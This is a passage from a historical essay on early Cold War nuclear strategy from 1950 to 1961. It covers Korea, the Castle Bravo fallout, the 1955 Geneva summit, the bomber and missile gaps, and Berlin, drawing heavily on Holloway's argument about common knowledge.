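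The historian Marc Trachtenberg (1999) argues in *Making Grand Strategy* that the build-up had an aggressive purpose. *NSC 68* called for rolling back Soviet power, and Nitze later described its strategy as "taking increased risks of general war" to get a satisfactory settlement. Truman's government began to rearm in late 1950, but the military balance took two years to change, and by then Truman was about to leave office. Trachtenberg finds that in practice the United States never tried to do more than defend the status quo. According to an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable on his work, he also thinks the impulse towards preventive war was much stronger during the Cold War than many scholars believe. His evidence on *NSC 68* supports the narrower point that officials who rejected a deliberate attack could still favour policies that made war more likely.

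Holloway notes that in the early 1950s Stalin too believed a year of maximum danger was near, and his successors abandoned the idea after his death.

### China's decision and Truman's press conference

The Korean War began in June 1950, when North Korea invaded the South with Stalin's support. Holloway concludes that the Chinese revolution mattered more to Stalin than the Soviet bomb, since Stalin knew how few bombs he had. Four weeks after the Soviet Union tested its bomb in August 1949, the Soviet leadership told the North Korean leader, Kim Il Sung, not to attack. Stalin changed his mind in January 1950, and he explained to Kim that the Chinese communists had won their civil war and could now pay more attention to Korea.

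The bomb mattered more in China's decision. As American and other United Nations forces advanced into North Korea that autumn, Chinese leaders debated whether to intervene. Opponents feared that the United States would use atomic bombs to avoid defeat. Supporters argued that China's alliance with the Soviet Union, which now had the bomb too, would deter the Americans. Stalin encouraged Mao, telling him that the United States was not ready for a "big war" and that China and the Soviet Union together were stronger than the United States and Britain.

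China intervened in Korea, and the United States did not use the bomb. The Chinese who favoured intervention had predicted this correctly, but their reasoning may have been only partly right. They were relying on a very small Soviet arsenal to deter an American nuclear attack, and Washington had other reasons for restraint. The far larger American arsenal had not deterred China from attacking American troops.

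On 30 November 1950, with those troops in retreat, a reporter asked Truman whether the measures he was considering included the atomic bomb. "That includes every weapon that we have," Truman answered (Truman Library, 1950). He added that there had always been active consideration of its use, though he did not want to see it used on innocent people. Later he said that the military commander in the field would have charge of the weapons, "as he always has", which made it sound as if General Douglas MacArthur could decide to use the bomb. The White House issued a correction the same day, saying that by law only the president could authorise its use and that Truman had not done so.

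Truman had reserved the decision to use the bomb for himself since August 1945, and Holloway finds that he never seriously considered using it in Korea. But his allies could not know that. According to Time's *An Airplane Named Cathay*, people across Europe suddenly thought a third world war might be imminent. Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, flew to Washington within days.

Truman later told the diplomat Philip Jessup, who recorded the conversation, that he had assured Attlee he would not consider using the bomb without consulting Britain. He had refused to put this in writing, because if a man's word was no good, writing it down would not make it better. On the last day of the talks, Acheson told Attlee that the public statement should not include a promise of consultation (University of Toronto Libraries, *13 December 1950*). Britain, Canada and the United States then argued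 over whether Washington had promised to "consult" or only to "inform". *Great Britain, the United States, and Consultation over Use of the Atomic Bomb* (Jones, 2011) shows that British governments kept asking for a formal agreement, while the Americans remained determined to decide alone.

Europeans were alarmed because they did not know who controlled the weapon or what that person intended. A government can clear up both questions if others believe it. In this case the confusion probably strengthened restraint, because it brought Attlee to Washington to press for it. It could have been more dangerous if Chinese or Soviet leaders had taken Truman's answer as a sign of an imminent attack, but there is little evidence that they did.

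### Few uses for the bomb in Korea

Officials in the Pentagon and the State Department studied how the United States might use atomic bombs in the war and mostly found difficulties. Korea had few good targets. A bomb would do little to soldiers who were spread out, and where the armies were fighting at close quarters, it might also kill United Nations troops. Chinese cities and the bases in Manchuria, across the border, offered larger targets, but attacking them would widen a war that Washington wanted to contain. The NATO allies were strongly opposed. Using the bomb on Asians a second time could also damage America's standing in Asia.

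Truman still used bombers as signals. In July 1950 he sent nuclear-capable B-29s to Britain and Guam, but without atomic bombs. In April 1951 he authorised sending both bombers and atomic weapons to Guam in case the Soviet Union entered the war. These were the first atomic weapons the United States had sent overseas since 1945. He withdrew them in July, when armistice talks began.

Dwight Eisenhower, who became president in January 1953, was more willing to consider using the bomb. On 11 February he told the National Security Council that the United States should think about using tactical atomic weapons in Korea. His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, complained that the Soviet Union had succeeded in "setting atomic weapons apart from all other weapons". On 31 March Eisenhower said he and Dulles completely agreed that "somehow or other the tabu" on using atomic weapons would have to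 be destroyed. His government hinted that it might use atomic weapons to end the war, and sent some to Guam.

The two sides signed an armistice on 27 July 1953, and Eisenhower later claimed that the nuclear threat had made it possible. Holloway, using evidence from Russian archives, considers Stalin's death on 5 March the key event, whatever part the threats played. If he is right, the main obstacle to peace was gone more than three weeks before Eisenhower spoke of destroying the nuclear taboo.

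### How a false lesson carries over

Eisenhower knew that Stalin had died, but he could not see how the death had changed Soviet thinking about the war. A hypothetical example shows why this uncertainty mattered. Suppose a leader thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that nuclear threats can make a communist government settle. The leader expects an armistice to follow a threat 90 per cent of the time if threats work, and 30 per cent of the time if they do not and nothing else has changed. When the armistice comes, the leader should raise the probability that threats work from 50 to 75 per cent. But if Stalin's death made an armistice 90 per cent likely with or without the threat, the armistice is no evidence either way, and the probability should stay at 50 per cent.

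If a successful threat in the next crisis would gain 10 and a failed one would lose 20, through humiliation or a wider war, then a threat with an even chance of success loses 5 on average. A leader who wrongly puts that chance at 75 per cent expects to gain 2.5, and so makes a threat that a better-informed leader would avoid.

The opponents know why they settled, so the two sides enter the next crisis with different beliefs about what a threat can achieve. Fearon found this kind of disagreement dangerous. It is also hard to correct, because a government that had given in to a threat would want to deny it, which makes any denial weak evidence.

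Holloway finds that Eisenhower's belief in nuclear threats underpinned his New Look defence policy. He approved its main document, NSC 162/2, on 30 October 1953. In a war, the United States would treat nuclear weapons "as available for use as other munitions", and in peacetime it would threaten to use them to discourage local aggression as well as a major Soviet attack. Eisenhower also wanted a cheaper policy, because the defence budget had tripled between 1950 and 1953 and he thought it was harming the economy. He might have relied more on nuclear weapons even without the lesson he drew from Korea, but that lesson made it easier to believe the cheaper policy would work. He later made nuclear threats in crises over islands off the Chinese coast.

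NSC 162/2 took a less alarming view of Soviet intentions than NSC 68. It judged a Soviet attack unlikely in the near future and predicted that once both countries had plenty of nuclear weapons, both would be reluctant to start a general war. NSC 68 had foreseen the same two large arsenals but warned that they might encourage an attack. In the preventive-war calculation, the newer forecast lowers q and makes waiting more attractive. No test available in 1953 could show which forecast was right.

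### Why neither happened

At a press conference on 11 August 1954, a reporter asked Eisenhower about growing calls for preventive war. He answered that such a war was supposed to be a quick action that avoided a catastrophe later, and that it made no sense if it left several cities in ruins and many thousands of people dead or injured (Eisenhower 1954, *The President's News Conference*). "That isn't preventive war; that is war," he said. When another reporter asked whether his objections were only military, he said he also had moral, political and other reasons, but had seen no use in listing them when the idea was already unthinkable. A president would hardly have endorsed preventive war in public, so the answer is better evidence of how he reasoned about the damage such a war would do than of what he might have considered in private.

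Scholars disagree about why the United States did not attack during its nuclear monopoly. *Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), a report for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, finds most of the usual explanations incomplete. The United States had few bombs but could have built more, and its army was weak because it had chosen to demobilise. Many people believed that bombing could not force a surrender, even though Japan had surrendered. The report gives most weight to a moral aversion to striking first, since Americans saw themselves as people who fought only after being attacked. Quester similarly concludes that a liberal democracy could not have started a war of mass destruction in cold blood.

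The moral aversion to preventive war was real, and *NSC 68* cites it as sufficient to rule out an attack. But the paper puts the military objection first, as Eisenhower did. Truman never received an official estimate that forecast a quick and easy victory, so he never had to choose between such a victory and his conscience. He wrote in his memoirs that war prevents nothing "except peace". Gentile warns that Truman was applying later ideas about deterrence to the late 1940s, when his planners were thinking mainly about how to win a war.

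Ignorance sometimes favoured restraint in these years. For example, planners left fire out of their damage estimates, and so underestimated what the bomb could do. If the estimate of the Soviet stockpile was too high, it made an immediate attack look riskier, but it also brought forward the date when waiting would seem dangerous.

The practical objections to using the bomb in Korea were mostly correct and did not depend on ignorance of its effects. Uncertainty mattered more in deciding whether to widen the war, because American officials could not tell whether bombing Manchuria would bring in the Soviet Union. Stalin was as anxious as Truman to avoid the "big war". China's leaders took a greater gamble by sending their army against a nuclear power based on a guess about what would restrain it.

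## 1952–1956: The hydrogen bomb and the discovery of fallout

On 1 November 1952, the United States carried out the first full-scale test of a hydrogen bomb, or thermonuclear weapon, at Eniwetok, an atoll in the Marshall Islands. The device, called Mike, released as much energy as about 10 million tons of TNT (10 megatons), more than 700 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, and left a crater a mile wide. In 1949, American planners had doubted that dropping atomic bombs on seventy Soviet cities would win a war. Now a handful of weapons like Mike could wreck the largest city in the world, and nobody yet knew how far their radioactive debris would spread.

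### How a hydrogen bomb works

A fission bomb splits heavy atoms of uranium or plutonium. Each split releases neutrons that split more atoms, until the material blows itself apart. The size of such a bomb is limited because too much uranium or plutonium in one place starts a chain reaction by itself. Two weeks after Mike, the United States tested a fission bomb of half a megaton, which was close to the practical limit.

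Fusion joins light atoms instead, usually two heavy forms of hydrogen called deuterium and tritium. They fuse only at temperatures of tens of millions of degrees, so a hydrogen bomb uses a fission bomb to set them off. The fission bomb emits intense X-rays, whose energy compresses a separate package of fusion fuel before the blast can scatter it. The fuel ignites and releases very fast neutrons, which split the surrounding uranium. Designers can make the explosion bigger by adding more fusion fuel. Splitting the uranium supplied about three-quarters of Mike's energy and produced most of the radioactive material, because split uranium atoms leave radioactive fragments.

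Mike burned liquid deuterium, which needed refrigeration. The device weighed 80,000 pounds and filled a three-storey building, so no aircraft could have dropped it. Castle Bravo, the first test in the next Pacific series, used a solid fuel, lithium deuteride. The lithium serves as a source of tritium during the explosion. Its lighter form, lithium-6, works like this:

lithium-6 + neutron → helium + tritium

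Only 40 per cent of the lithium in Bravo was lithium-6. The rest was lithium-7, which the designers expected to contribute almost nothing. But a fast enough neutron breaks up lithium-7 as well:

lithium-7 + fast neutron → helium + tritium + neutron

This reaction makes tritium and also gives back a neutron, which can react with more lithium or split more uranium. The bomb therefore held much more usable fuel than its designers had calculated. They predicted a yield of five or six megatons, according to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*, but the actual yield was 15. The lithium-7 reaction is the standard explanation, though the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) points out that the government still keeps the details of the miscalculation secret.

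### The Bravo test

The United States exploded Bravo on a reef at Bikini Atoll early on 1 March 1954. Within five hours, potentially lethal fallout was landing on the northern islands of Rongelap Atoll, more than 100 miles away.

*Castle Bravo* (Kunkle and Ristvet 2013), an official history, shows that the unexpected yield, which many accounts blame, was only part of the trouble. On 18 February the designers had sent the test team an upper limit that allowed for a yield as high as 15 megatons, which they described as "not expected" but told the team to allow for in safety planning. William Ogle, who led the scientific group, used an even higher figure to set safe distances for aircraft, which may have saved their crews. The history is defensive in places, but on this point it draws on messages from before the test. It also describes a later Castle test of 7 megatons, close to Bravo's planned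 yield, whose cloud was 45 miles wide after ten minutes. A Bravo explosion of the expected size would probably have contaminated the same atolls.

The more serious mistake was about where the debris would go, and it came partly from the results of the Mike test. Before Mike, officials admitted they knew nothing about fallout from such a large explosion, so they moved everyone off Eniwetok and put the people of the nearest inhabited atoll on a ship. After the test, searchers could account for only about 5 per cent of the debris. Some of the test staff concluded the rest had risen into the stratosphere, the calm upper layer of the atmosphere, and would stay there until it had thinned out and lost most of its radioactivity. Their superiors did not treat this theory as proven, but they judged the precautions for Mike unrealistic and, with budgets shrinking, planned Bravo without evacuating the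 neighbouring atolls.

The forecasters left a margin for error, but it could not make up for their misunderstanding of the cloud. They assumed that dangerous fallout would last 12 hours instead of six, included smaller particles than before and widened the area downwind. But they based their forecast on a column of debris 15 miles across. Ten minutes after the explosion, the top of the real cloud was 75 miles across and growing, and pulverised coral coated with radioactive material was already falling from it.

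Norair Lulejian, an air force officer who studied fallout, wrote afterwards that scaling up the results of a small test in Nevada would have shown the danger. Kunkle and Ristvet found that naval scientists had done such a calculation months before Bravo, and that it placed the inhabited atolls well outside the hazardous area. The Nevada bomb yielded 1.1 kilotons, less than a ten-thousandth of Bravo's yield, and had gone off over dry desert soil.

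The test force evacuated Rongelap on 3 March and Utirik, another atoll, the next day, moving 236 islanders and 28 American servicemen in all. Anyone who had stayed on Rongelap would eventually have received about 180 roentgens from Bravo. The people of Utirik received about 17 before they left, well above the test staff's normal limit of 3.9. Commanders decided not to evacuate the roughly 400 people on Ailuk because they expected a lifetime dose there of somewhat under 20 roentgens. Kunkle and Ristvet note that ships and housing were available, and estimate that about 665 island residents were overexposed in total.

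A Japanese fishing boat, the *Fukuryu Maru* or *Lucky Dragon*, was about 85 miles east of the explosion, outside the zone that the navy had closed to shipping. Ash fell on its 23 crew members. Later research suggests they received about 290 roentgens. The radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died on 23 September. Some American doctors blamed infection from his many blood transfusions, while the National Security Archive describes a liver ailment that radiation may have made worse. Radiation could have contributed to his death under either explanation, since he would not have had the transfusions without the exposure.

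The boat reached its home port on 14 March, and two days later the story was in the international press. Washington could no longer keep the test's effects secret. It would not tell Japanese doctors what the ash contained, but Japanese scientists analysed it themselves. Their results became public because Japan had no atomic secrecy law. On 31 March Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, told reporters that the wind had shifted unexpectedly. The weather officers objected, because their forecast had been within the normal margin of error. Strauss also said that a hydrogen bomb could destroy any city. The navy enlarged the closed zone from 57,000 to 570,000 square miles.

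### What leaders concluded

Eisenhower was alarmed well before Bravo. After his election he received a report on Mike, and in his January 1953 inaugural address he said science seemed ready to give mankind "the power to erase human life from this planet". Three weeks later he told the National Security Council to consider using atomic weapons in Korea. He apparently saw no contradiction, because he distinguished between using small bombs on a battlefield and fighting a general war with hydrogen bombs.

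Churchill, who was prime minister again, also reacted to Mike. On 17 February 1954 Sterling Cole, the congressman who chaired the joint committee on atomic energy, described the test in a speech in Chicago. Churchill consulted his experts and wrote to Eisenhower before the *Lucky Dragon* reached port. *Prime Minister Churchill to President Eisenhower* (1954), the copy of the letter in Churchill's papers, is dated 8 March, though Holloway gives 9 March. Churchill said that four or five of the latest bombs would kill several million people in London. Worse, he wrote, an enemy could explode a hydrogen bomb in the sea upwind of Britain and let the radioactive cloud drift over the country.

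In the letter, Churchill argued that superiority in numbers would soon matter much less, since a side with 500 bombs and a side with 200 might both be destroyed. But he also feared that the weaker side would have a strong reason to strike by surprise, and he mentioned Pearl Harbor. He proposed that the leaders meet, because both sides might now know enough "to outline the doom-laden facts to each other". A year later, Churchill (1955) was more hopeful about the balance of terror itself, and told the House of Commons that safety would be "the sturdy child of terror".

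On 12 March 1954 Georgy Malenkov, the Soviet premier, said in a speech that a new world war with modern weapons would mean "the end of world civilization". Soviet doctrine held that such a war would destroy only capitalism. That same month Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet bomb programme, and several colleagues drafted an article that went further, estimating that about a hundred large hydrogen bombs could make life impossible everywhere on Earth. Their minister sent the draft to Malenkov, Khrushchev and the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, on 1 April, but the leadership did not publish it.

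By the end of April Malenkov had gone back to saying that a war would bring down capitalism. Khrushchev, the Communist Party leader and his rival for power, still attacked him over the original statement at a party meeting in January 1955, and Malenkov lost the premiership the next month. Khrushchev later told an Egyptian journalist that when he first learned the facts about nuclear weapons, in 1953, he could not sleep for several days, so the attack is poor evidence that he thought a nuclear war could be won. At the party congress of February 1956 he declared that war was no longer inevitable, because the Soviet Union now had the means to prevent it.

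Khrushchev objected to Malenkov's words partly out of ambition, but he also had reason to worry that a leader who admits war would be the end of everything leads his opponents to expect him to give way. Stalin had hidden his worry about the atomic bomb for the same reason. Leaders' public statements about nuclear war were therefore unreliable, even when the leaders privately agreed about it. In early 1955, nobody in Washington could know that the men who had denounced Malenkov had read Kurchatov's warning.

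Kurchatov's estimate of a hundred bombs was far too pessimistic, but the error favoured restraint. Fallout that spread round the world would harm the attacker even if the victim never fired back. In the model of pre-emption, it adds equally to the loss from striking first (C1) and the loss from being struck first (C2). If these losses are 30 and 100 without fallout, and fallout adds 70 to each, the threshold for striking first rises from 0.3 to about 0.6.

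### Geneva, July 1955

Eisenhower believed that the Soviet leaders did not want war because it would endanger their hold on power. But their nuclear forces were growing, and he wanted to be sure they understood what those weapons would do. In July 1955 he met them and the British and French leaders in Geneva, at the first such summit since Potsdam. At dinner he explained that a country which used modern weapons "genuinely risked destroying itself". He said a major war would destroy the Northern Hemisphere because of the prevailing winds.

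Eisenhower returned to the subject on 20 July over lunch with Marshal Georgy Zhukov, the Soviet defence minister, whom he had known in occupied Berlin. According to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of the Conversation at the President's Luncheon* (1955), Eisenhower said that not even scientists could tell what would happen if two hundred hydrogen bombs exploded in a short time, but that fallout might destroy entire nations and possibly the whole hemisphere. Zhukov said he had seen the power of these weapons on manoeuvres. He added that if each country dropped three or four hundred bombs on the other on the first day of a war, it would be impossible to say what would happen to the atmosphere.

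Neither man claimed to know the answer, but they agreed that the worst possible result was intolerable and that nobody could rule it out. In this case, uncertainty about a weapon's effects encouraged caution because both sides were uncertain about the same thing and told each other so.

They had more trouble with intentions. Zhukov said he would stake his head that nobody in the Soviet leadership was planning aggression, and Eisenhower replied that he believed him. But the next day Eisenhower proposed "Open Skies", which would let each country fly over the other's territory to check for preparations for war (CNA's *Working with the Adversary*, 2023). Zhukov had told him at lunch that inspecting airfields and other large installations would be entirely possible in principle, but the Soviet government rejected the plan.

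Back home, Eisenhower spoke on television of a growing realisation that all-out nuclear war "could be practically race suicide". Anthony Eden, who had succeeded Churchill that April, concluded that no country at Geneva wanted war and that each understood why. Khrushchev recalled in his memoirs that he left Geneva encouraged because he believed the Soviet Union's enemies probably feared it as much as it feared them. In April 1956 he told an American official that nearly everyone knew war was unacceptable.

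### Holloway's argument about common knowledge

Holloway uses these statements to explain why the nuclear powers showed restraint. He argues that by the mid-1950s the leader of each nuclear power understood that nuclear war was unacceptable "in some profound, if ill-defined, way", and knew that the other leaders understood this too. Holloway thinks this shared understanding restrained and reassured them at a time when the military balance gave both sides a reason to strike first. The United States might have destroyed much of the Soviet force in a first strike, and the Soviet Union could have hit the nearby American bases before the bombers there took off.

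Each leader's horror of war might not have been enough to prevent one. Suppose, as an invented example, that an American and a Soviet leader both regard nuclear war as a catastrophe, but that either would suffer a loss of 60 by striking first and 100 by being struck first. Neither would choose war over peace, yet either would attack if he became more than 60 per cent sure that the other was about to.

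If the American leader knows only that war would be a catastrophe, he may still fear that the Soviet leader expects to win one. If he learns that the Soviet leader also understands the danger, he can rule out an attack out of ambition, but the Soviet leader may still attack out of fear if he thinks the Americans expect to win. If the American leader puts the chance of that at 70 per cent, he strikes first. War then starts even though both leaders knew it would be a catastrophe and the American leader knew that the Soviet leader knew. To feel safe, the American leader needs to know that the Soviet leader knows that he understands the danger, and the Soviet leader needs to be able to count on the American leader knowing this.

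Nobody reasons through endless layers of this kind, and people who hear the same thing at the same table do not need to. When Eisenhower described fallout at dinner, the Soviet leaders heard him and he saw them hear it. Secret reports could not have created this shared knowledge. Kurchatov's draft told the Soviet leaders much of what Eisenhower told them a year later, but it did not reassure Eisenhower, because he did not know they had read it.

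It also helped that Eisenhower's guests could check what he said about fallout with their own physicists, since he had an obvious interest in frightening them. They had no comparable way to check what he said about his intentions. Rivals can come to agree about a weapon's physical effects without trusting each other. The failure of Open Skies shows how much harder it was to reach the same kind of agreement about forces and plans.

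The evidence for Holloway's claim is stronger for the first layers than for the later ones. Eden and Khrushchev wrote their accounts years afterwards, and most of the statements concern what other leaders wanted or feared rather than what they knew about each other's knowledge. Eisenhower gave one clear public example of a further layer in March 1959, when he said in a broadcast that the Soviet rulers were well aware that global war could destroy civilisation, so anyone in Moscow who heard him then knew that he knew the Soviet rulers understood this. The record cannot show how much difference this knowledge made, because Holloway also credits the fear of retaliation and the danger of starting an unnecessary war.

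### Plans for victory

Military planning at first seems to be evidence against Holloway. By 1960 the Soviet and American general staffs both expected a war to begin with a full-scale nuclear attack on the enemy's nuclear forces, command centres and industry, and both planned to win. Marshal Vasily Sokolovskii, the chief of the Soviet General Staff, declared that a third world war would inevitably end in the victory of communism. General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, assured President Kennedy in 1961 that the American plan should allow the United States "to prevail". Each side also thought it had to be able to strike first if the other was about to attack.

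This evidence does not contradict Holloway's claim, which is about political leaders. Officers have to plan for a war whether or not their government would choose to fight it, and a president who thinks such a war would be a catastrophe may still want a plan in case one comes. In a lecture, *Soviet Nuclear Strategy in the Shadow of Nuclear War*, Holloway asks what strategy is appropriate for an unacceptable war, a question neither general staff could avoid.

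But the plans made the shared belief less reassuring. Eisenhower and Khrushchev could agree that nobody should want a nuclear war and still not agree on what either would do once one seemed certain. A leader who expected an attack within the hour might still have preferred to strike first, and his generals had made plans for it. Each side also judged the other by these preparations. Zhukov complained to Eisenhower that NATO commanders spoke of being ready to annihilate the Soviet Union from bases near its borders, and asked what his country could do except look to its defences.

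### Mao on surviving a nuclear war

Mao Zedong publicly rejected the idea that nuclear war would be the end of civilisation. He had called the atomic bomb a "paper tiger" in 1946. In January 1955 he told the Finnish ambassador that the United States could not annihilate the Chinese people with its small stock of atomic bombs. His most notorious remarks came at a meeting of communist leaders in Moscow in November 1957. He said that if the worst happened, perhaps half of mankind would die, but the other half would survive, imperialism would be gone and the whole world would become socialist.

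This does not strictly contradict Holloway, whose claim covers only people who could launch nuclear weapons, since China had none until 1964. But the claim is a little too narrow, because China had been a Soviet ally since 1950 and a war that Mao started could have drawn in Khrushchev.

Mao may not have believed what he said, since a country without the bomb had good reason to appear unafraid of American nuclear threats. In the same month that he spoke to the Finnish ambassador, the Chinese leadership decided to spend scarce money on building its own nuclear weapons, which suggests that it did not consider them paper tigers. Mao was also cautious in practice. After Eisenhower made nuclear threats over the offshore islands in March 1955, China said that it wanted a peaceful settlement.

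Other governments couldn't tell what Mao privately believed, and that mattered more to them than the belief itself. Common knowledge depends on everyone being confident that everyone else understands, and a leader who publicly denies what others understand can weaken that confidence even if he is bluffing. Khrushchev recalled being appalled by Mao's Moscow speech. In 1963 and 1964, American officials worried about what such a leader would do with the bomb, and they considered attacking China's nuclear plants before it could test one.

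## 1954–1962: Nuclear threats, false missile estimates, Berlin and Cuba

The leaders who met at Geneva in 1955 left convinced that none of them wanted a nuclear war. Nuclear threats continued over the next seven years, however, and in October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to war. Fear of war made each leader unlikely to start one deliberately, but each also knew that the others were afraid and could try to exploit that fear. Holloway recounts that Khrushchev said in 1958 that "the people with the strongest nerves will be the winners".

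### Threats over Taiwan and Suez

Eisenhower came to these crises believing that nuclear threats had ended the Korean War. In 1954 his officials discussed using nuclear weapons to relieve a besieged French force at Dien Bien Phu in Vietnam, but he took no action and made no open threat. In 1954 and again in 1958, communist artillery shelled Jinmen and Mazu (then spelled Quemoy and Matsu), two island groups a few miles off the Chinese coast that the Nationalist government on Taiwan still held. Eisenhower decided that defending Taiwan meant holding the islands, and in March 1955 and August 1958 he made it clear that he was willing to use nuclear weapons if China attacked them. Holloway concludes that he was not bluffing.

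Each crisis ended when China said it wanted a peaceful settlement, which made nuclear threats look successful again, but Eisenhower may have deterred an invasion that Mao was not planning. Mao seems to have wanted mainly to show that China was a power to be reckoned with. In 1958 he also wanted international tension to help him mobilise the country for the Great Leap Forward, his crash programme of economic change. He meant the shelling as a political gesture, while Eisenhower had decided that losing the islands would justify using nuclear weapons. A local commander who went a little further than Mao intended could have started a war that neither leader wanted.

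Khrushchev made his first nuclear threat over Egypt, where Britain and France had landed troops to regain control of the Suez Canal. On 5 November 1956 he sent notes to London and Paris threatening missile attacks, and a similar note to their ally, Israel. The next day Britain decided to stop, and France had to follow. American financial pressure was working at the same time, so Khrushchev had little evidence of his own influence. He still concluded that nuclear threats worked, the same kind of false lesson that Eisenhower had drawn from Korea. Unlike Eisenhower, he didn't have the weapons he threatened to use, so he also concluded that bluffs worked. To keep bluffing, he needed other governments not to know how few long-range weapons he had.

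### The bomber and missile gaps

The Soviet air force had already misled the Americans about its bombers. At an air display in 1955, it flew what were probably the same ten Bison heavy bombers past the reviewing stand in different formations. These may have been the only Bisons in existence, but observers thought they had seen at least 20. Allowing for aircraft under repair, they inferred that there might be 40, according to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*.

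In 1954 American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have about 100 jet heavy bombers by mid-1959. The 1957 estimate for 1959 was 250 to 450 heavy bombers and tankers, and the 1958 estimate cut that to between 100 and 150, according to a comparison by the president's son, *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*. The categories differ slightly, but after four years of collecting evidence, the estimate was again close to the 1954 figure.

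American analysts had overestimated the Soviet bomber force partly because they filled gaps in the evidence with guesses about what Soviet leaders must want. In a March 1956 estimate, reprinted in the CIA history, they openly admitted assuming that Soviet leaders would have to rely on bombers to attack the United States and would therefore build many of them. They added that the Soviet Union might concentrate on missiles instead, which it did. Soviet factories built fewer than 100 Bison bombers.

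The first good evidence came from the U-2, an American spy plane that flew too high for Soviet fighters to reach. In the summer of 1956 U-2 pilots photographed nine Soviet bomber bases and found no Bisons at any of them. The Soviet Union could still have been building them, as the Cold War Museum's *The Impact of U.S. Aerial Reconnaissance during the Early Cold War (1947-1962)* points out. But the photographs were enough for the White House to refuse the air force's request for extra B-52 bombers, according to an account from the C&E Museum.

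American intelligence then made a larger error, about Soviet missiles. In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. That December, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs ready for use sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961. By February 1960 the forecast for mid-1961 had fallen to between 140 and 200 launchers. The estimate of September 1961, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, put the actual number at 10 to 25, and the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970) calls even that somewhat high.

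The first Soviet ICBM worked, but it was huge and needed elaborate launching facilities. American analysts later concluded that the Soviet leaders had decided around 1958 to deploy only a few and wait for a better design. But in February 1959 Khrushchev said that the Soviet Union had organised mass production of ICBMs. Two CIA analysts accepted this as fact in June.

Bird and Bird, in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, partly blame the inflated missile estimates on the armed services' competition for the defence budget. In 1960 the air force, whose budget would gain most from a Soviet missile threat, forecast about 200 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1961, while the army and navy expected about 50. But self-interest can't be the whole explanation, because the CIA, which had no missile programme to fund, also forecast far too many.

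The analysts knew their evidence was weak. In February 1961 Sherman Kent, preparing a briefing for the director of the CIA, wrote that the evidence on missile production was "fragmentary and equivocal". He said the intelligence agencies would have preferred to give no numbers, but the weapon was too important for them to stay silent. Readers who saw a forecast of 140 to 200 launchers could easily miss how much of it was guesswork.

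The mistake took so long to correct because the U-2 never covered enough ground. Suppose the Soviet Union had ten missile sites scattered at random, and American photographs covered a tenth of the possible locations. The chance of missing all ten would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, so finding nothing would prove little. With half the area covered, the chance would be 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. The first successful American spy satellite, in August 1960, brought back more usable photography than all 24 U-2 flights over the Soviet Union. By September 1961 the agencies thought they had good coverage of more than half of the most likely areas. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, had also reported that Khrushchev was bluffing.

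With this evidence, forecasts improved quickly. The September 1961 estimate predicted 75 to 125 Soviet ICBM launchers for mid-1963, and a later estimate in State Department records gave 105 to 120 for October 1963. The air force dissented from the 1961 estimate and predicted about 250.

By 1962 the United States had a large lead in missiles. Holloway counts 203 American ICBMs against 36 Soviet ones, and 144 American missiles on submarines against 72. Eisenhower had never shared the fear of a Soviet lead, because the U-2 photographs showed no sign of a fast-growing missile force. But that fear, which Khrushchev had fed by exaggerating his strength, had helped to start or speed up about a dozen American programmes for long-range attack. The United States would have built ICBMs anyway, though probably with less urgency.

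### Berlin, 1958–1961

On 27 November 1958 Khrushchev announced that he would sign a peace treaty with East Germany within six months. The treaty would in effect end the rights under which American, British and French troops stayed in West Berlin, a western enclave deep inside East Germany. Soviet forces around the city were far stronger than the western garrison. If they took West Berlin, NATO might have to choose between accepting the loss and using nuclear weapons.

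Khrushchev knew that nuclear war would be a catastrophe and that Eisenhower knew it too. He hoped that this would make Eisenhower back down, and told Washington that "only madmen" would start a world war to preserve western privileges in Berlin. Holloway observes that starting one to end those privileges would also have been mad.

Both leaders agreed that war would be horrific, but this could not settle the dispute because neither could tell from it how much the other cared about Berlin. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that neither will accept more than a 5 per cent risk of nuclear war. Khrushchev can risk a move against the city if it would probably lead only to a small conventional fight, with a 2 per cent chance of nuclear war, but not if any fight there has a 20 per cent chance of becoming nuclear.

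Eisenhower made the second possibility more believable by consistently denying that a war in Europe could stay conventional, which made the Soviet advantage in ground forces much less useful. Khrushchev dropped his deadline, and in March 1959 Eisenhower told Americans that standing firm was the best way to reduce the risk of war.

Khrushchev tried again with John Kennedy, who became president in January 1961. At their meeting in Vienna that June, he set another six-month deadline, hoping Kennedy would be easier to pressure. Kennedy also refused to give way. In August, East Germany began building the Berlin Wall, which stopped its citizens from leaving for the West. American and Soviet forces still had some tense confrontations in the city, but both sides could accept the arrangement the wall created.

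Kennedy disliked depending on the threat of general war, so he sent more troops to Germany to give himself other choices if fighting began. In the example above, more choices would make a western response more credible, but they might also lower the risk Khrushchev ran by starting a fight. Holloway thinks Eisenhower's approach worked in Berlin. Since Khrushchev failed against both presidents, the outcome does not show which approach was better.

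Kennedy also explored a limited first strike against Soviet nuclear forces. Satellites had shown how few ICBMs the Soviet Union had, and although this correction to the missile estimates removed one danger, it made a US first strike more plausible. In the model of pre-emption, a smaller and better-mapped Soviet force lowers the expected losses from striking first. But according to the September 1961 estimate, even this small force was a grave threat to several American cities, and many more Soviet missiles could reach Western Europe.

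When Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in October 1964, one of them drafted an indictment in case he resisted. It said that he had wanted to frighten the Americans over Berlin, that "they did not take fright", and that the Soviet Union then had to retreat. Holloway finds this hard to disagree with, even though the draft was meant to discredit Khrushchev.

### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

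During the Berlin crisis, each leader could see what the other was demanding. The economist Thomas Schelling worried about a different kind of crisis, in which neither side demands anything and each attacks only because it fears the other will. He imagined a householder who goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would like the burglar to leave, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

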